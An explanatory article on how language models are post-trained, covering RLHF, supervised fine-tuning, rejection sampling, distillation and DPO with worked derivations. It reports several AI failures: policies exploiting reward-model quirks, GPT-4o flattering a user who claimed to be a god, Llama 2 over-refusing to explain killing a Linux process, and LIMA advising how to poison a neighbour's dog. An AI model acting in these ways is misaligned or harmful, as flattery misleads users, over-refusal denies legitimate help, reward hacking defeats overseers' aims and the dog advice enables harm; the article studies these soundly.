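# Alternatives to RLHF for tuning language models, and when a model may be released untuned

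## Base models and how RLHF tunes them

A large language model is a neural network that predicts text. Developers usually build one in two phases, pretraining and post-training. In pretraining, they run the network over an enormous amount of text from the web, books and code, and adjust its parameters so that it gives a higher probability to each next token (a word or a piece of a word). The result is called a base model. Post-training adds skills such as mathematics and using software tools. It also includes alignment tuning, which is meant to make the model follow instructions and keep to rules of conduct, such as refusing to help with a crime.

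Reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF) was the standard method of alignment tuning for several years. People compare answers from the model, and a learning algorithm trains the model to produce more answers like the ones they preferred. Developers have since found methods that replace some or all of RLHF, and some also publish base models without alignment tuning.

### Why a base model continues text

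A base model assigns a probability to each possible next token, given the tokens so far. To generate text, a program draws one token from that distribution, appends it, and repeats. The model continues a question as it would any other text, and the most likely continuation of a question on a web page may well be another question. Given "What is the capital of France?", a base model may continue by asking for the capitals of Germany and Italy.

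*Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (Lambert, 2025) compares how two models responded to the prompt "The president of the united states in 2006 was". Both correctly named George W. Bush. Llama 3.1 405B Base, Meta's 405-billion-parameter base model, continued with "George W. Bush, the governor of Florida in 2006 was Jeb Bush". It then produced text about an executive order on faith-based organisations, a deadline under an internet gambling law, what looks like a search query about plant breeders' rights, and the fact that 2009 began on a Thursday. Tülu 3 405B, which the Allen Institute for AI made by post-training a Llama 3.1 model, replied "George W. Bush was the president of the United States in 2006", added his dates in office, and stopped.

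GPT-3, OpenAI's 2020 base model, behaved in much the same way. In *Training language models to follow instructions with human feedback*, Ouyang, Wu and colleagues (2022) asked it in French for a short story about a frog who travels back to ancient Greece, and it produced three more requests for stories. When they asked what a certain list did in a piece of code, it produced four multiple-choice options. The researchers chose these prompts to illustrate the behavior, and they note that GPT-3 did answer the code question about half the time, so it had the ability but users could not rely on it.

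### The three stages of RLHF

RLHF begins with supervised fine-tuning (SFT), which trains the model to reproduce example answers. The loss, the quantity that training makes as small as possible, is the one used in pretraining:

$$\mathcal{L}_{\mathrm{SFT}}(\theta) = -\sum_{(x,\,y^\star)} \sum_{t} \log \pi_\theta\!\left(y^\star_t \mid x,\, y^\star_{<t}\right)$$

Here $x$ is a prompt, $y^\star$ is the example answer, $y^\star_t$ is its $t$-th token, and $y^\star_{<t}$ are the tokens before it. The policy $\pi_\theta$ is the language model being trained, with parameters $\theta$, treated as a probability distribution over answers to a prompt. Only the answer's tokens count towards the loss, so the model is not trained to predict users' questions. Developers also wrap every example in a fixed template, with special markers for the start and end of each speaker's turn. After this training, the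 model reliably answers prompts that use the template.

SFT shows the model one acceptable answer per prompt, but not which answers are worse. In the second stage, people supply that information by marking which of two or more answers to a prompt they prefer. This is often far easier than writing down what makes an answer good. Developers then train a reward model, a network that predicts these choices. It is usually a copy of the SFT model with the final layer changed to output a single number, the score $r_\phi(x, y)$ of answer $y$ to prompt $x$, where $\phi$ are the reward model's parameters.

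The link between scores and choices is the Bradley-Terry model, a standard statistical model of paired comparisons. It supposes that each item has a hidden positive strength, and that a judge picks item $i$ over item $j$ with probability $p_i/(p_i+p_j)$. Writing each strength as $e$ raised to the power of a score gives

$$P(y_w \succ y_l \mid x) = \sigma\big(r_\phi(x,y_w) - r_\phi(x,y_l)\big), \qquad \sigma(z) = \frac{1}{1+e^{-z}}$$

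where $y_w$ is the preferred answer, $y_l$ the rejected one, $\succ$ means "is preferred to", and $\sigma$ is the logistic function, which turns any number into a probability. Equal scores give even odds. A lead of one point gives a probability of about 73%, and a lead of two points about 88%. Training minimises $-\log \sigma\big(r_\phi(x,y_w) - r_\phi(x,y_l)\big)$, averaged over the comparisons, which pushes the preferred answer's score up relative to the other's. Only the gap matters: adding the same constant to every score changes nothing.

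In the third stage the model writes answers of its own, the reward model scores them, and reinforcement learning changes the policy to raise the score. The objective is expected reward minus a penalty for moving too far:

$$\max_{\pi}\; \mathbb{E}_{x\sim D,\; y\sim \pi(\cdot\mid x)}\big[r_\phi(x,y)\big] \;-\; \beta\, D_{\mathrm{KL}}\big(\pi(\cdot\mid x)\,\|\,\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(\cdot\mid x)\big)$$

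$\mathbb{E}$ is an average over prompts $x$ from a dataset $D$ and answers $y$ sampled from the policy $\pi$. The reference model $\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}$ is a frozen copy of the starting point, normally the SFT model. $D_{\mathrm{KL}}$ is the KL divergence, which measures how far one probability distribution is from another. Here it is the average of $\log \pi(y\mid x) - \log \pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(y\mid x)$ over answers drawn from the policy. It is zero when the two models assign the same probabilities, and it becomes large when the policy often produces text that the reference model would hardly ever produce. The penalty, like the reward, is averaged over the prompts in $D$. The developer chooses $\beta$, the weight on the penalty. A higher $\beta$ keeps the policy closer to the reference model, even where moving further away would increase the reward.

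The penalty matters because the reward model only approximates human judgement. It learned from comparisons between answers that mostly came from the SFT model or a similar one, so its scores are least reliable on text unlike those answers.

The usual algorithm for this stage is proximal policy optimisation (PPO). For each batch of sampled answers, PPO estimates an advantage $A$ for every token: how much better things turned out than expected at that point. The expectation comes from a value network, one more model that predicts the eventual reward from a half-finished answer. PPO then makes tokens with a positive advantage likelier and tokens with a negative advantage less likely, within limits. Let $\rho$ be the probability of a token under the updated policy divided by its probability under the policy that wrote the batch. PPO maximises the average of

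$$\min\big(\rho A,\; \mathrm{clip}(\rho,\, 1-\varepsilon,\, 1+\varepsilon)\,A\big)$$

where the clip function holds $\rho$ between $1-\varepsilon$ and $1+\varepsilon$. If $\varepsilon$ is 0.2, making a good token more than 1.2 times as likely as before earns nothing further, so the incentive to push it higher on that batch disappears. The same holds for a bad token once its probability has dropped below 0.8 times the old value. After a few steps the algorithm throws the batch away and samples new answers.

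### InstructGPT

Researchers first used RLHF on simulated robots and Atari games, and then on narrow language tasks such as summarising. Ouyang and colleagues at OpenAI made the three stages a standard recipe for general assistants when they tuned GPT-3 to produce the InstructGPT models. When OpenAI released ChatGPT later in 2022, it said it had used the same methods with slight differences in how it collected data.

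About 40 contractors, hired through Upwork and the data company Scale AI, did the labelling. They had passed a screening test for spotting harmful outputs and handling sensitive topics. Most were English speakers living in the United States or Southeast Asia. The SFT stage used about 13,000 prompts, some written by the contractors and the rest submitted by OpenAI's customers. The reward model used 33,000 prompts. For each one, a contractor ranked four to nine answers, which yields 6 to 36 pairs. Reinforcement learning used another 31,000 customer prompts and no new labels. Any two contractors agreed on which answer was better about 73% of the time, so even a perfect reward model would have been predicting a noisy signal.

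The contractors then compared models on prompts from customers whose data was not used in training. They preferred the outputs of the InstructGPT model with 1.3 billion parameters to those of untuned GPT-3 with 175 billion. When both models had 175 billion parameters, they preferred InstructGPT 85% of the time. GPT-3 did better when the researchers put a few worked examples before the prompt, but the contractors still preferred InstructGPT 71% of the time. The model tuned with SFT alone ranked between GPT-3 with examples and InstructGPT. Other contractors, who had produced none of the training data, preferred InstructGPT at about the same rate.

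Well over half of the customers' prompts asked for open-ended writing or brainstorming, where doing what the user asked matters a lot, so the headline result does not show that the small model knew as much as the large one. On TruthfulQA, a test of whether models repeat common falsehoods, the larger InstructGPT models beat GPT-3, but the 1.3-billion-parameter model did slightly worse than an untuned model of the same size.

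The tuning also took far less computing power than pretraining. Training the largest InstructGPT model with PPO took 60 petaflop/s-days (a petaflop/s-day is a day's work at a million billion operations a second), compared with 3,640 for pretraining GPT-3. OpenAI concluded in *Aligning language models to follow instructions* (2022) that tuning mostly "unlocks" abilities the model already gained in pretraining. Lambert holds a similar view of light post-training, but thinks this view fits frontier models less and less as developers spend more of their computing power on reinforcement learning.

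InstructGPT's safety results were mixed. It made up facts about half as often as GPT-3 on tasks where the answer had to come from a supplied text (21% against 41%). When told to be respectful, it produced about 25% fewer toxic outputs than GPT-3. Without that instruction the advantage disappeared, and when told to be toxic it was much more toxic than GPT-3. The contractors had put helpfulness first when labelling the training data, and the model followed even harmful instructions. Developers later trained models to refuse such requests by choosing feedback that rewarded refusal.

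RLHF also made the model somewhat worse on academic tests of reading comprehension and translation, a decline that Ouyang and colleagues call an "alignment tax". Mixing pretraining text into the reinforcement learning stage reversed most of it.

### Why developers looked for alternatives

One reason was that few academic or open-source groups could pay for human preference data. Lambert puts the price of a serious dataset at hundreds of thousands of dollars, or millions. The data also becomes less useful as the model changes, because it works best when the answers being compared come from a recent version of the model in training. A team therefore has to buy it in weekly batches and may discard much of the early delivery.

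PPO also requires a lot of computing resources. The policy, reference model, reward model and value network must all be available during training, and each can be as large as the model being tuned. They are also difficult to get working together. Ouyang and colleagues found that training a reward model with 175 billion parameters could be unstable, and used one with 6 billion throughout, even to tune their largest policy.

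A more fundamental problem is over-optimisation, in which answers get worse past some point even as the reward model's score keeps rising. Lambert describes a 2022 test in which Anthropic researchers split a set of human comparisons in half, fitted a reward model to each half, and trained a policy against one of the two. After roughly 150,000 training samples, further gains on that reward model stopped carrying over to the other, because the policy had begun to exploit quirks of the one it was trained against. Larger policies, groups of reward models and a stronger KL penalty all reduce the effect, but Lambert regards it as unavoidable as long as the reward is a learned model.

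The fault can also lie in the human judgements. Ouyang and colleagues told their contractors to reward humility about uncertain matters. When asked what happens if someone fires a cannonball at a pumpkin, InstructGPT replied that there was no way to predict it accurately, and the researchers suspect that their instruction was the cause. A worse case came in April 2025, when an update to OpenAI's GPT-4o made the model flatter its users to an extreme degree. It praised a user who claimed to feel like both a god and a prophet. Preference data that gives too much weight to supportive answers can reinforce this behaviour.

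In 2023 users mocked Meta's Llama 2 chat model for declining to explain how to "kill" a process on a Linux computer. Some complaints blamed "too much RLHF" for such over-refusal (refusing a request that the model should have answered). Lambert attributes it mainly to the developers' guidelines for the data, along with deployment settings such as the system prompt (standing instructions the model receives before the user's message). If that is right, a model trained on the same data with a new algorithm would have refused too.

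### Three questions for comparing methods

RLHF is now one of several tuning methods. Much of its feedback has shifted from people to AI models, as Lambert noted in *An introduction to reinforcement learning from human feedback and post-training* (2026). The methods that compete with RLHF or work alongside it differ mainly in three ways.

- Where does the feedback come from? It may come from human comparisons, example answers, another AI model, a set of written principles or a program that checks the result.
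- What does training optimise? In RLHF it is the score of a learned reward model, less the KL penalty. Direct preference optimisation (DPO) aims at the same objective but trains on the comparisons themselves, with no separate reward model, while rule-based rewards put explicit rules in the place of learned preferences.
- Does the model produce answers during training? Offline data is fixed before training begins. On-policy data is sampled from the model as it trains, so the feedback bears on mistakes the model is making now. PPO learns from on-policy answers, though the human comparisons behind its reward model are usually older. People also use "on-policy" more loosely, for preference data whose answers come from a recent version of the same model.

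## Imitation: example answers, filtered samples and distillation

The simplest alternative to RLHF is to stop after its first stage, supervised fine-tuning, and train only on good answers. The answers can come from people, from the model's own samples, filtered to keep the best, or from a stronger model. They can also be drafts that an AI model has revised to fit written principles.

The SFT loss, known as cross-entropy, depends only on the probability the model gave to each token of the example answer. The loss for a token is 0.11 if the model gave it a probability of 0.9, and 0.69 if it gave 0.5. In the second case, the other half of the probability could be on a harmless synonym or on the first word of a dangerous instruction, and the loss would still be 0.69. Cross-entropy therefore cannot rank answers by how bad they are. Because probabilities add up to one, making the example more likely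 makes bad answers less likely, but it does the same to good answers that differ from the example. The loss also weighs every token equally, so a comma counts as much as a digit in a dose of medicine.

### LIMA and small curated datasets

Even so, this objective did surprisingly well in *LIMA*. Zhou, Liu and colleagues (2023) tuned Meta's 65-billion-parameter LLaMA base model on 1,000 prompts and answers, about 750,000 tokens. They took 750 of the examples from Stack Exchange, wikiHow and a Reddit forum for short fiction, wrote 200 themselves, and drew the last 50 from an existing collection of language tasks. They wanted the prompts to vary and the answers to share one style. For instance, they kept only highly rated Stack Exchange answers of moderate length and dropped any written in the first person.

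Crowd workers then compared LIMA's answers with those of other models on 300 new prompts. They preferred GPT-4's answer in 57% of cases and rated LIMA's as good or better in the other 43%. LIMA's answer was rated as good or better in 46% of comparisons with Anthropic's Claude, 58% with Google's Bard and 65% with DaVinci003, an OpenAI model tuned with RLHF. LIMA also beat a model of the same size tuned on 52,000 examples. The researchers wrote 230 of the test prompts themselves, and they acknowledge that the writers of those prompts had been in close contact with the writers of the training prompts.

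Zhou and colleagues took the result as support for their "superficial alignment hypothesis", which says that a model learns nearly all its knowledge and abilities in pretraining, and that alignment tuning teaches it which format to use with users. Two further experiments also supported the hypothesis. Adding 30 example conversations raised the share of excellent replies in live, multi-turn chats from 45% to 76%. Training a smaller model on 16 times as many Stack Exchange examples did not improve the quality of its answers, as graded by ChatGPT.

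The model was weaker at refusing harmful requests. Its training set had 13 examples of such refusals, and Zhou and colleagues tested it on 30 sensitive prompts. It responded safely to 80% of them, but to only 6 of the 10 with malicious intent, and it did worst when the intent was implicit. When asked what to slip into the food of a neighbour's barking dog so that the effect would look natural, it recommended an antihistamine and gave guidelines for using it.

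The careful curation may have mattered less than it seemed. In *Long Is More for Alignment*, Zhao, Andriushchenko and colleagues (2024) tuned models on the 1,000 longest answers from standard datasets, and these models consistently outperformed ones tuned on curated sets such as LIMA's.

The more damaging evidence concerns skills. In *Revisiting the Superficial Alignment Hypothesis*, Raghavendra, Nath and Hendryx (2024) tuned one copy of the Llama 3 8B base model on LIMA's data and another on 1,000 worked school mathematics problems. On GSM8K, a benchmark of such problems, the LIMA copy got 14.7% right and the other 46.5%. Yet when GPT-4o compared the same answers side by side, it preferred the LIMA copy's 84% of the time and the more accurate model's less than 1% of the time. LIMA's own evaluation relied on such preferences. Formatting errors levelled off after about 100 training examples,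 while reasoning errors kept falling with more. Accuracy rose roughly as a power of the number of examples.

The dispute is partly about what "already knows" means. Vergara-Browne, Patil and colleagues (2026), in *Operationalising the Superficial Alignment Hypothesis via Task Complexity*, propose measuring it by the length of the shortest program that reaches a given score on a task using the model's weights. The program can contain training examples, small changes to the weights, or only a prompt. They found programs of about 151 kilobytes that brought pretrained models to strong performance on some tasks. Getting the best performance they observed from a base model typically took programs of megabytes to gigabytes, and post-training made the required programs several orders of magnitude shorter. On this account, a small dataset can be enough for strong performance, but reaching the best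 performance takes far more information than a thousand examples hold.

In practice, developers of general assistants have used more data. According to Lambert, Tülu 3 (2024) used about a million instruction examples, far more than InstructGPT. But quantity seems to matter less for correcting specific behavioral faults. *Automated Researchers Can Mitigate Well-characterized Alignment Failures* (2026) compared 1,449 methods that AI research agents had devised for fixing such faults, and the better methods generally did not use more data than the others. The methods also differed in many other ways, including their objectives, so the comparison does not show whether adding data to any one of them would have helped.

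### Rejection sampling

A model can also supply its own examples. In rejection sampling, the developer draws $n$ answers to each prompt from the current model, scores them, keeps the best one and fine-tunes on it. The score may come from a reward model or from a program that checks the result. Meta tuned Llama 2 partly this way. The training step is still imitation, and the scores are used only to choose which answers the model imitates.

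Drawing $n$ answers and returning the best, with no training at all, is called best-of-$n$ sampling. The usual estimate of how far it moves the model from its starting point is

$$D_{\mathrm{KL}}\big(\pi^{(n)}\,\|\,\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}\big) \approx \log n - \frac{n-1}{n}$$

where $\pi^{(n)}$ is the distribution of the selected answers and the logarithm is natural, so the unit is the nat. To see where this comes from, describe each answer by its rank $u$, the fraction of the reference model's answers that score no higher. A single random answer is equally likely to have any rank between 0 and 1. The best of $n$ has density $n u^{n-1}$, which piles up near 1. The KL divergence is the average of $\log(n u^{n-1})$ under that density, or $\log n + (n-1)\,\mathbb{E}[\log u]$, and the average of $\log u$ works out at $-1/n$.

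For $n = 4$ the estimate is $1.386 - 0.75$, or about 0.64 nats. For $n = 16$ it is about 1.84. Each doubling of $n$ doubles the compute needed for sampling and adds slightly less than 0.7 nats.

The formula is an upper bound on the divergence, as Beirami, Agarwal and colleagues (2024) proved in *Theoretical Guarantees on the Best-of-n Alignment Policy*, though many papers have treated it as exact. Suppose a model gives one of two answers, one good and one bad, with equal probability. Best-of-4 returns the bad answer only when all four draws are bad, one time in 16, and the true divergence is about 0.46 nats. As $n$ increases, the true divergence never exceeds about 0.69 nats, while the formula grows without limit. The formula is close to the true divergence when $n$ is modest and every possible answer is very improbable, as with long free-form text.

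Beirami and colleagues also showed that best-of-$n$ beats a single answer from the reference model at most $n/(n+1)$ of the time, as judged by the scorer, because each of $n+1$ independent draws is equally likely to be the best. Best-of-4 therefore wins at most 80% of comparisons and best-of-16 at most 94%. If the scorer is a learned reward model, a larger $n$ also makes it more likely that the selected answer scored well because of the reward model's errors. Both results apply to the selection procedure, which a model fine-tuned on the selected answers only approximates.

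Experiments disagree on how much a developer loses by discarding bad answers instead of training against them. *A Minimalist Approach to LLM Reasoning* (2025) reports that a method trained only on correct samples matched or beat both PPO and a repeated form of DPO. The same work examined GRPO (group relative policy optimisation), a reinforcement learning algorithm that compares several answers to one prompt and makes the below-average ones less likely. The largest gain came from dropping prompts for which every sampled answer was wrong.

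*Is it RL or Data?* (2026) reached a different result on a synthetic counting task with a small base model, Qwen3-4B-Base. With the same prompts, checking program and number of samples, GRPO scored 8 to 9 percentage points higher than rejection sampling. On a third, hand-picked set of prompts, the gap was 10.9 points. Repeating rejection sampling for three rounds with fresh samples closed about 30% of that gap, so fresh data explains part of GRPO's advantage. Learning from wrong answers may explain some of the rest, but the experiment did not isolate its effect.

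### Distillation from a teacher

In distillation, a student model learns from a teacher model. The most common form needs only the teacher's text. The teacher answers a large set of prompts, and the developer fine-tunes the student on the answers. If the developer can also read the teacher's probabilities, the student can learn from the whole distribution over next tokens, which carries more information than a single token because it also shows which alternatives were nearly as likely.

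Developers have relied heavily on distillation to make small models that reason at length before answering. In *OpenThoughts*, Guha, Marten and colleagues (2025) fine-tuned Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct, an already post-trained model, on 1.2 million worked solutions from a larger model, QwQ-32B. With no reinforcement learning of its own, the student solved 53% of the problems in AIME 2025, an American mathematics competition. A comparable model that the Chinese company DeepSeek had distilled from its R1 model scored about 15 points lower on AIME and about 20 points lower on graduate-level science questions.

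The recipe came from more than a thousand controlled experiments. DeepSeek-R1 was a worse teacher than QwQ-32B, even though it scored higher on the target benchmarks. Filtering out answers that looked wrong gave no significant improvement, but enlarging the dataset by sampling 16 answers to each question helped a lot.

Training on more examples helps models learn to reason, which LIMA's results would not have suggested. The earlier projects LIMO and s1 tried to teach reasoning with about a thousand hand-picked problems, and Guha and colleagues outperformed both with larger datasets. *NaturalThoughts* (2025) found that student models kept improving up to 500,000 distilled examples, even when the researchers chose the examples at random.

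### On-policy distillation

A student trained on the teacher's answers only practises continuing the teacher's text, but once deployed it has to continue its own. If it makes a wrong step in a proof, nothing in its training shows what to do next, because the teacher would not have been in that position. *A Survey of On-Policy Distillation for Large Language Models* (Song and Zheng, 2026) traces the problem to older work on imitation in robotics and control. In that setting, a small error rate $\epsilon$ on the expert's path can lead to a total error of order $\epsilon T^2$ over $T$ steps in the worst case, so an answer twice as long can accumulate four times as much error.

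On-policy distillation has the student write the answer while the teacher scores it. The student responds to a prompt. The teacher then reads the response and computes, at each position, the probabilities it would have given to the next token. Training makes the student's distribution more like the teacher's at those positions:

$$\mathcal{L}(\theta) = \mathbb{E}_{x\sim D,\; y \sim \pi_\theta(\cdot\mid x)}\left[\frac{1}{|y|}\sum_t D_{\mathrm{KL}}\big(\pi_\theta(\cdot \mid x, y_{<t})\,\|\,\pi_T(\cdot \mid x, y_{<t})\big)\right]$$

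where $\pi_T$ is the teacher and $|y|$ is the number of tokens in the answer. A cheaper version looks only at the token the student actually wrote and uses $\log \pi_T(y_t) - \log \pi_\theta(y_t)$ as its advantage, in the role that the value network's estimate helps to fill in PPO. If the student gave a token a probability of 0.5 and the teacher would have given it 0.05, the advantage is $-2.3$ and the token becomes less likely. If the figures are 0.4 and 0.8, it is $+0.7$ and the token becomes more likely. Ordinary reinforcement learning often has a single score for the whole answer, so it learns much less from each sample.

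The KL divergence here runs in the opposite direction from ordinary distillation. Fine-tuning on the teacher's answers minimises the forward KL, which averages over what the teacher would write. This heavily penalises the student for giving a low probability to anything the teacher might have written, so the student learns to cover the full range of the teacher's answers. The reverse KL averages over what the student writes. It penalises the student for producing text to which the teacher gives a low probability, but adds little penalty for leaving out some of the teacher's good answers.

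The difference appears when the student is too limited to copy the teacher exactly. Song and Zheng illustrate it with a teacher distribution that has two separate peaks and a student that can form only one. Under forward KL, the student spreads across both peaks and puts a lot of probability in the gap between them, where the teacher puts little. Under reverse KL, it settles on one peak and ignores the other. Missing a peak is usually the better failure for an assistant, although it makes the answers less varied.

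Xiaomi used the method in MiMo-V2-Flash, a model with 309 billion parameters. Ma, Wei and colleagues (2026) describe the procedure in *MOPD*. They first tuned one model by SFT, then used reinforcement learning to train several copies of it, each on one area such as mathematics, software or tool use. The SFT model then became the student, and the specialist in each area scored its answers in that area. The results, in percent, were as follows.

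| Benchmark | Student before | Specialist teacher | Student after |
|---|---|---|---|
| AIME 2025 (competition mathematics) | 89.3 | 93.9 | 94.1 |
| LiveCodeBench (programming) | 77.5 | 82.6 | 83.2 |
| IFBench (following precise instructions) | 55.4 | 68.9 | 66.7 |
| SWE-bench Verified (fixing real software bugs) | 67.8 | 74.2 | 73.4 |
| τ²-Bench (using tools) | 75.9 | 79.6 | 80.3 |

One model came close to every specialist and slightly outperformed some. These benchmarks all test skills, so they don't show whether refusals or honesty would transfer as well.

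A controlled comparison on a smaller model, Qwen3-30B-A3B, shows how much the on-policy part contributes. On a scale where 0 is the starting student and 1 is the specialists' level, on-policy distillation scored 0.94, reinforcement learning on all areas at once scored 0.88, and fine-tuning on the specialists' written answers scored 0.82. This fine-tuning matched the specialist at following instructions but closed only 65% of the gap in software engineering, where a single task can run to 50 turns.

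Ma and colleagues report that the teachers' scoring adds almost no running time, because it happens while the student is still writing other answers. The student also needed only 25,000 to 30,000 samples to reach the teachers' level in two of the areas, compared with 150,000 or more for joint reinforcement learning. But those figures leave out the training of the specialist teachers, each of which had already trained on 150,000 to 175,000 sampled answers. The developer also needs hardware to run the teachers.

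Distillation does not always deliver the full gains of post-training. *Reference-Free Post-Training of Open Large Language Models for Multilingual Machine Translation* (2026) distilled a 12-billion-parameter teacher into smaller translation models instead of running reinforcement learning on each one. The students came close to fully post-trained models of the same size but did not consistently match them. The teacher can also be the same size as the student. In *One Student, Many Teachers* (2026), the teacher is the student's own base model with a specially trained prompt added in front, and the student learns to work without the prompt.

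### The teacher's faults

A distillation loss is lowest when the student matches the teacher, including its errors. It contains no separate term for truth or for what users want. If the teacher invents references or refuses harmless questions, a student that copies it well will do the same. A developer can filter the teacher's answers before training, but needs some other standard to decide which ones are bad.

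Even a good teacher model can give bad guidance in on-policy distillation, because it has to continue text it would not have written itself, including the student's mistakes. Song and Zheng describe experiments in mathematics where the teacher's accuracy fell as the student's part of the answer grew longer. In another case, on questions about images, keeping more of the student's faulty reasoning shifted the teacher's preference from the right answer towards the student's wrong one.

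A stronger teacher doesn't solve this either. When Ma and colleagues replaced their mathematics specialist with Qwen3-235B-A22B, a much larger and more capable model, the student's score on AIME 2026 fell from 65% to 52%, slightly below where it had started. With a variant of the loss that compares the teacher's 64 most likely tokens at each position, training collapsed and the score dropped below 1%. The larger model's distribution was too far from the student's, so the loss penalized most of what the student wrote. The specialists had worked because they came from the same SFT model as the student and gained their extra skill through reinforcement learning.

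## Direct preference optimisation, step by step

Imitation methods learn only from good answers, while RLHF also learns from the worse answer in each preference pair. Direct preference optimisation (DPO) uses the same pairs but replaces RLHF's last two stages with one. In *Direct Preference Optimization* (2023), Rafailov, Sharma and colleagues derived a loss that trains the language model directly on the pairs.

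DPO appeared in May 2023. Lambert recalls in *Lecture 6*, part of a course on post-training, that many groups were then struggling to reproduce RLHF in the open, and that most open models their makers called "aligned" had been tuned only with SFT. People took until about the autumn to find data and settings that made DPO work well. Models such as Zephyr-Beta and Tülu 2 then made it popular.

The derivation starts from a formula for the policy that maximises the RLHF objective for any given reward. Rearranging the formula gives the reward in terms of the policy. A developer can then fit the policy directly to people's comparisons, in the same way they would fit a reward model.

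### The best policy for a given reward

The KL divergence in the RLHF objective is itself an average over the policy's answers, so for a single prompt $x$ the reward and the penalty fit inside one average:

$$\mathbb{E}_{y\sim\pi(\cdot\mid x)}\left[\, r(x,y) - \beta \log\frac{\pi(y\mid x)}{\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(y\mid x)} \,\right]$$

The aim is to find the policy $\pi$ that makes this as large as possible. Dividing by $\beta$ does not change which policy is best, and flipping the sign turns the task into making the result as small as possible. The rest needs two rules of logarithms: $\log a - \log b = \log(a/b)$, and $z = \log e^{z}$. The second rule turns $r/\beta$ into $\log e^{r/\beta}$, and the first merges it with the other logarithm:

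$$\mathbb{E}_{y\sim\pi}\left[\, \log\frac{\pi(y\mid x)}{\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(y\mid x)} - \frac{r(x,y)}{\beta} \,\right] = \mathbb{E}_{y\sim\pi}\left[\, \log\frac{\pi(y\mid x)}{\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(y\mid x)\, e^{\,r(x,y)/\beta}} \,\right]$$

This looks like a KL divergence between the policy and whatever is in the denominator. The denominator is the reference model's probability for the answer, multiplied by a factor that grows with the reward. It is not yet a probability distribution, because its values over all possible answers do not generally add up to 1. Dividing each value by their total fixes that. The total is

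$$Z(x) = \sum_{y} \pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(y\mid x)\, e^{\,r(x,y)/\beta}$$

and the resulting distribution is

$$\pi^{*}(y\mid x) = \frac{1}{Z(x)}\, \pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(y\mid x)\, e^{\,r(x,y)/\beta}$$

The quantity to minimise can be written as $D_{\mathrm{KL}}(\pi\,\|\,\pi^{*}) - \log Z(x)$. The second term depends on the prompt, the reward and the reference model, but not on $\pi$, so only the KL divergence affects which policy is best. The KL divergence is never negative and is zero only when the two distributions are identical. The best policy is therefore $\pi^*$.

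Suppose a prompt has only two possible answers, equally likely under the reference model, with rewards 1 and 0. At $\beta = 1$ the better answer has weight $0.5 \times e^{1} = 1.36$ and the other has weight 0.5. The weights sum to $Z = 1.86$, so the better answer has probability $1.36/1.86 = 0.73$. At $\beta = 0.5$ the factor $e^{1}$ becomes $e^{2}$, and the probability rises to 0.88. At $\beta = 0.1$ the probability is above 0.9999.

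The best policy at $\beta = 1$ still gives the worse answer 27% of the time because of the KL penalty. A policy that always gave the better answer would earn a reward of 1 but incur a KL penalty of 0.69, for a total of 0.31. The unchanged reference model would score 0.5. The best policy, which gives the better answer 73% of the time, scores 0.62.

Rafailov and colleagues took this formula from earlier work on reinforcement learning. The formula is hard to use because $Z(x)$ is a sum over every possible answer. If a model has a vocabulary of 100,000 tokens, there are $10^{500}$ different answers of 100 tokens. Developers cannot compute the sum, and even estimating it takes a lot of computation, so the formula alone does not give them a usable model.

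### From the policy back to the reward

DPO gets round this problem by solving the formula for the reward. Taking logarithms of both sides gives

$$\log \pi^{*}(y\mid x) = \log \pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(y\mid x) + \frac{r(x,y)}{\beta} - \log Z(x)$$

and rearranging gives

$$r(x,y) = \beta \log\frac{\pi^{*}(y\mid x)}{\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(y\mid x)} + \beta \log Z(x)$$

In the two-answer example with $\beta = 1$, the better answer's probability rose from 0.5 to 0.73. The logarithm of the ratio 0.73/0.5 is 0.38 and the logarithm of $Z$ is 0.62, which add up to 1, the original reward. For the worse answer, the two terms are $-0.62$ and $0.62$, which add up to 0.

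The awkward term $\log Z(x)$ is still there, but the Bradley-Terry model uses only the difference between two rewards. Both answers in a preference pair respond to the same prompt, so both rewards contain the same $\beta \log Z(x)$, and subtracting one from the other removes it:

$$P(y_w \succ y_l \mid x) = \sigma\big( \beta\,\ell^{*}(y_w) - \beta\,\ell^{*}(y_l) \big)$$

where $\ell^{*}(y)$, the log-ratio of answer $y$, is the logarithm of $\pi^{*}(y\mid x)/\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(y\mid x)$. A developer can now compute everything on the right-hand side from two language models. The same cancellation works when people rank several answers to a prompt instead of choosing between two.

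A reward written this way can produce any pattern of preferences that the Bradley-Terry model allows. Rewards that differ by an amount that depends only on the prompt lead to the same predicted preferences and the same best policy. Rafailov and colleagues proved that each set of such rewards contains exactly one that equals $\beta \log(\pi/\pi_{\mathrm{ref}})$ for some policy $\pi$. The proof assumes that $\beta$ is positive and that the reference model gives every answer a probability above zero.

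### The loss and the implicit reward

Nobody knows $\pi^*$, so DPO puts the model in training, $\pi_\theta$, in its place. The part of the reward that survives the subtraction becomes

$$\hat r_\theta(x,y) = \beta \log\frac{\pi_\theta(y\mid x)}{\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(y\mid x)}$$

This quantity is the implicit reward. It is positive if training has made an answer more likely than it was under the reference model, and negative if training has made it less likely. The margin of a pair is the chosen answer's implicit reward minus the rejected answer's. DPO adjusts the parameters until the margins predict people's choices as well as possible, by minimising

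$$\mathcal{L}_{\mathrm{DPO}}(\theta) = -\,\mathbb{E}_{(x,\,y_w,\,y_l)\sim D}\Big[ \log \sigma\big( \hat r_\theta(x,y_w) - \hat r_\theta(x,y_l) \big) \Big]$$

where $D$ is the dataset of preference pairs. This is the reward model's loss from RLHF, with the implicit reward in place of the score $r_\phi(x,y)$.

The loss for a pair depends on four log-probabilities, those of the chosen and rejected answers under both the policy and the reference model. Each is the sum of the log-probabilities of the answer's tokens. The core of the code is about four lines long. Because the reference model never changes, a developer can compute its log-probabilities once and store them, which Lambert says cuts peak memory use by about half.

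Training normally starts from a copy of the reference model, so at first every ratio is 1, every implicit reward is 0, and the loss on every pair is $\log 2$, or about 0.69. Suppose later in training, with $\beta = 0.1$, the log-ratio is $+2$ for the chosen answer in some pair and $-1$ for the rejected one. The chosen answer is then about 7.4 times as likely as under the reference model, and the rejected answer is about 0.37 times as likely. The implicit rewards are 0.2 and $-0.1$, so the margin is 0.3. The predicted probability that a person prefers the chosen answer is $\sigma(0.3) \approx 0.57$, and the loss is $-\log \sigma(0.3)$, or about 0.55.

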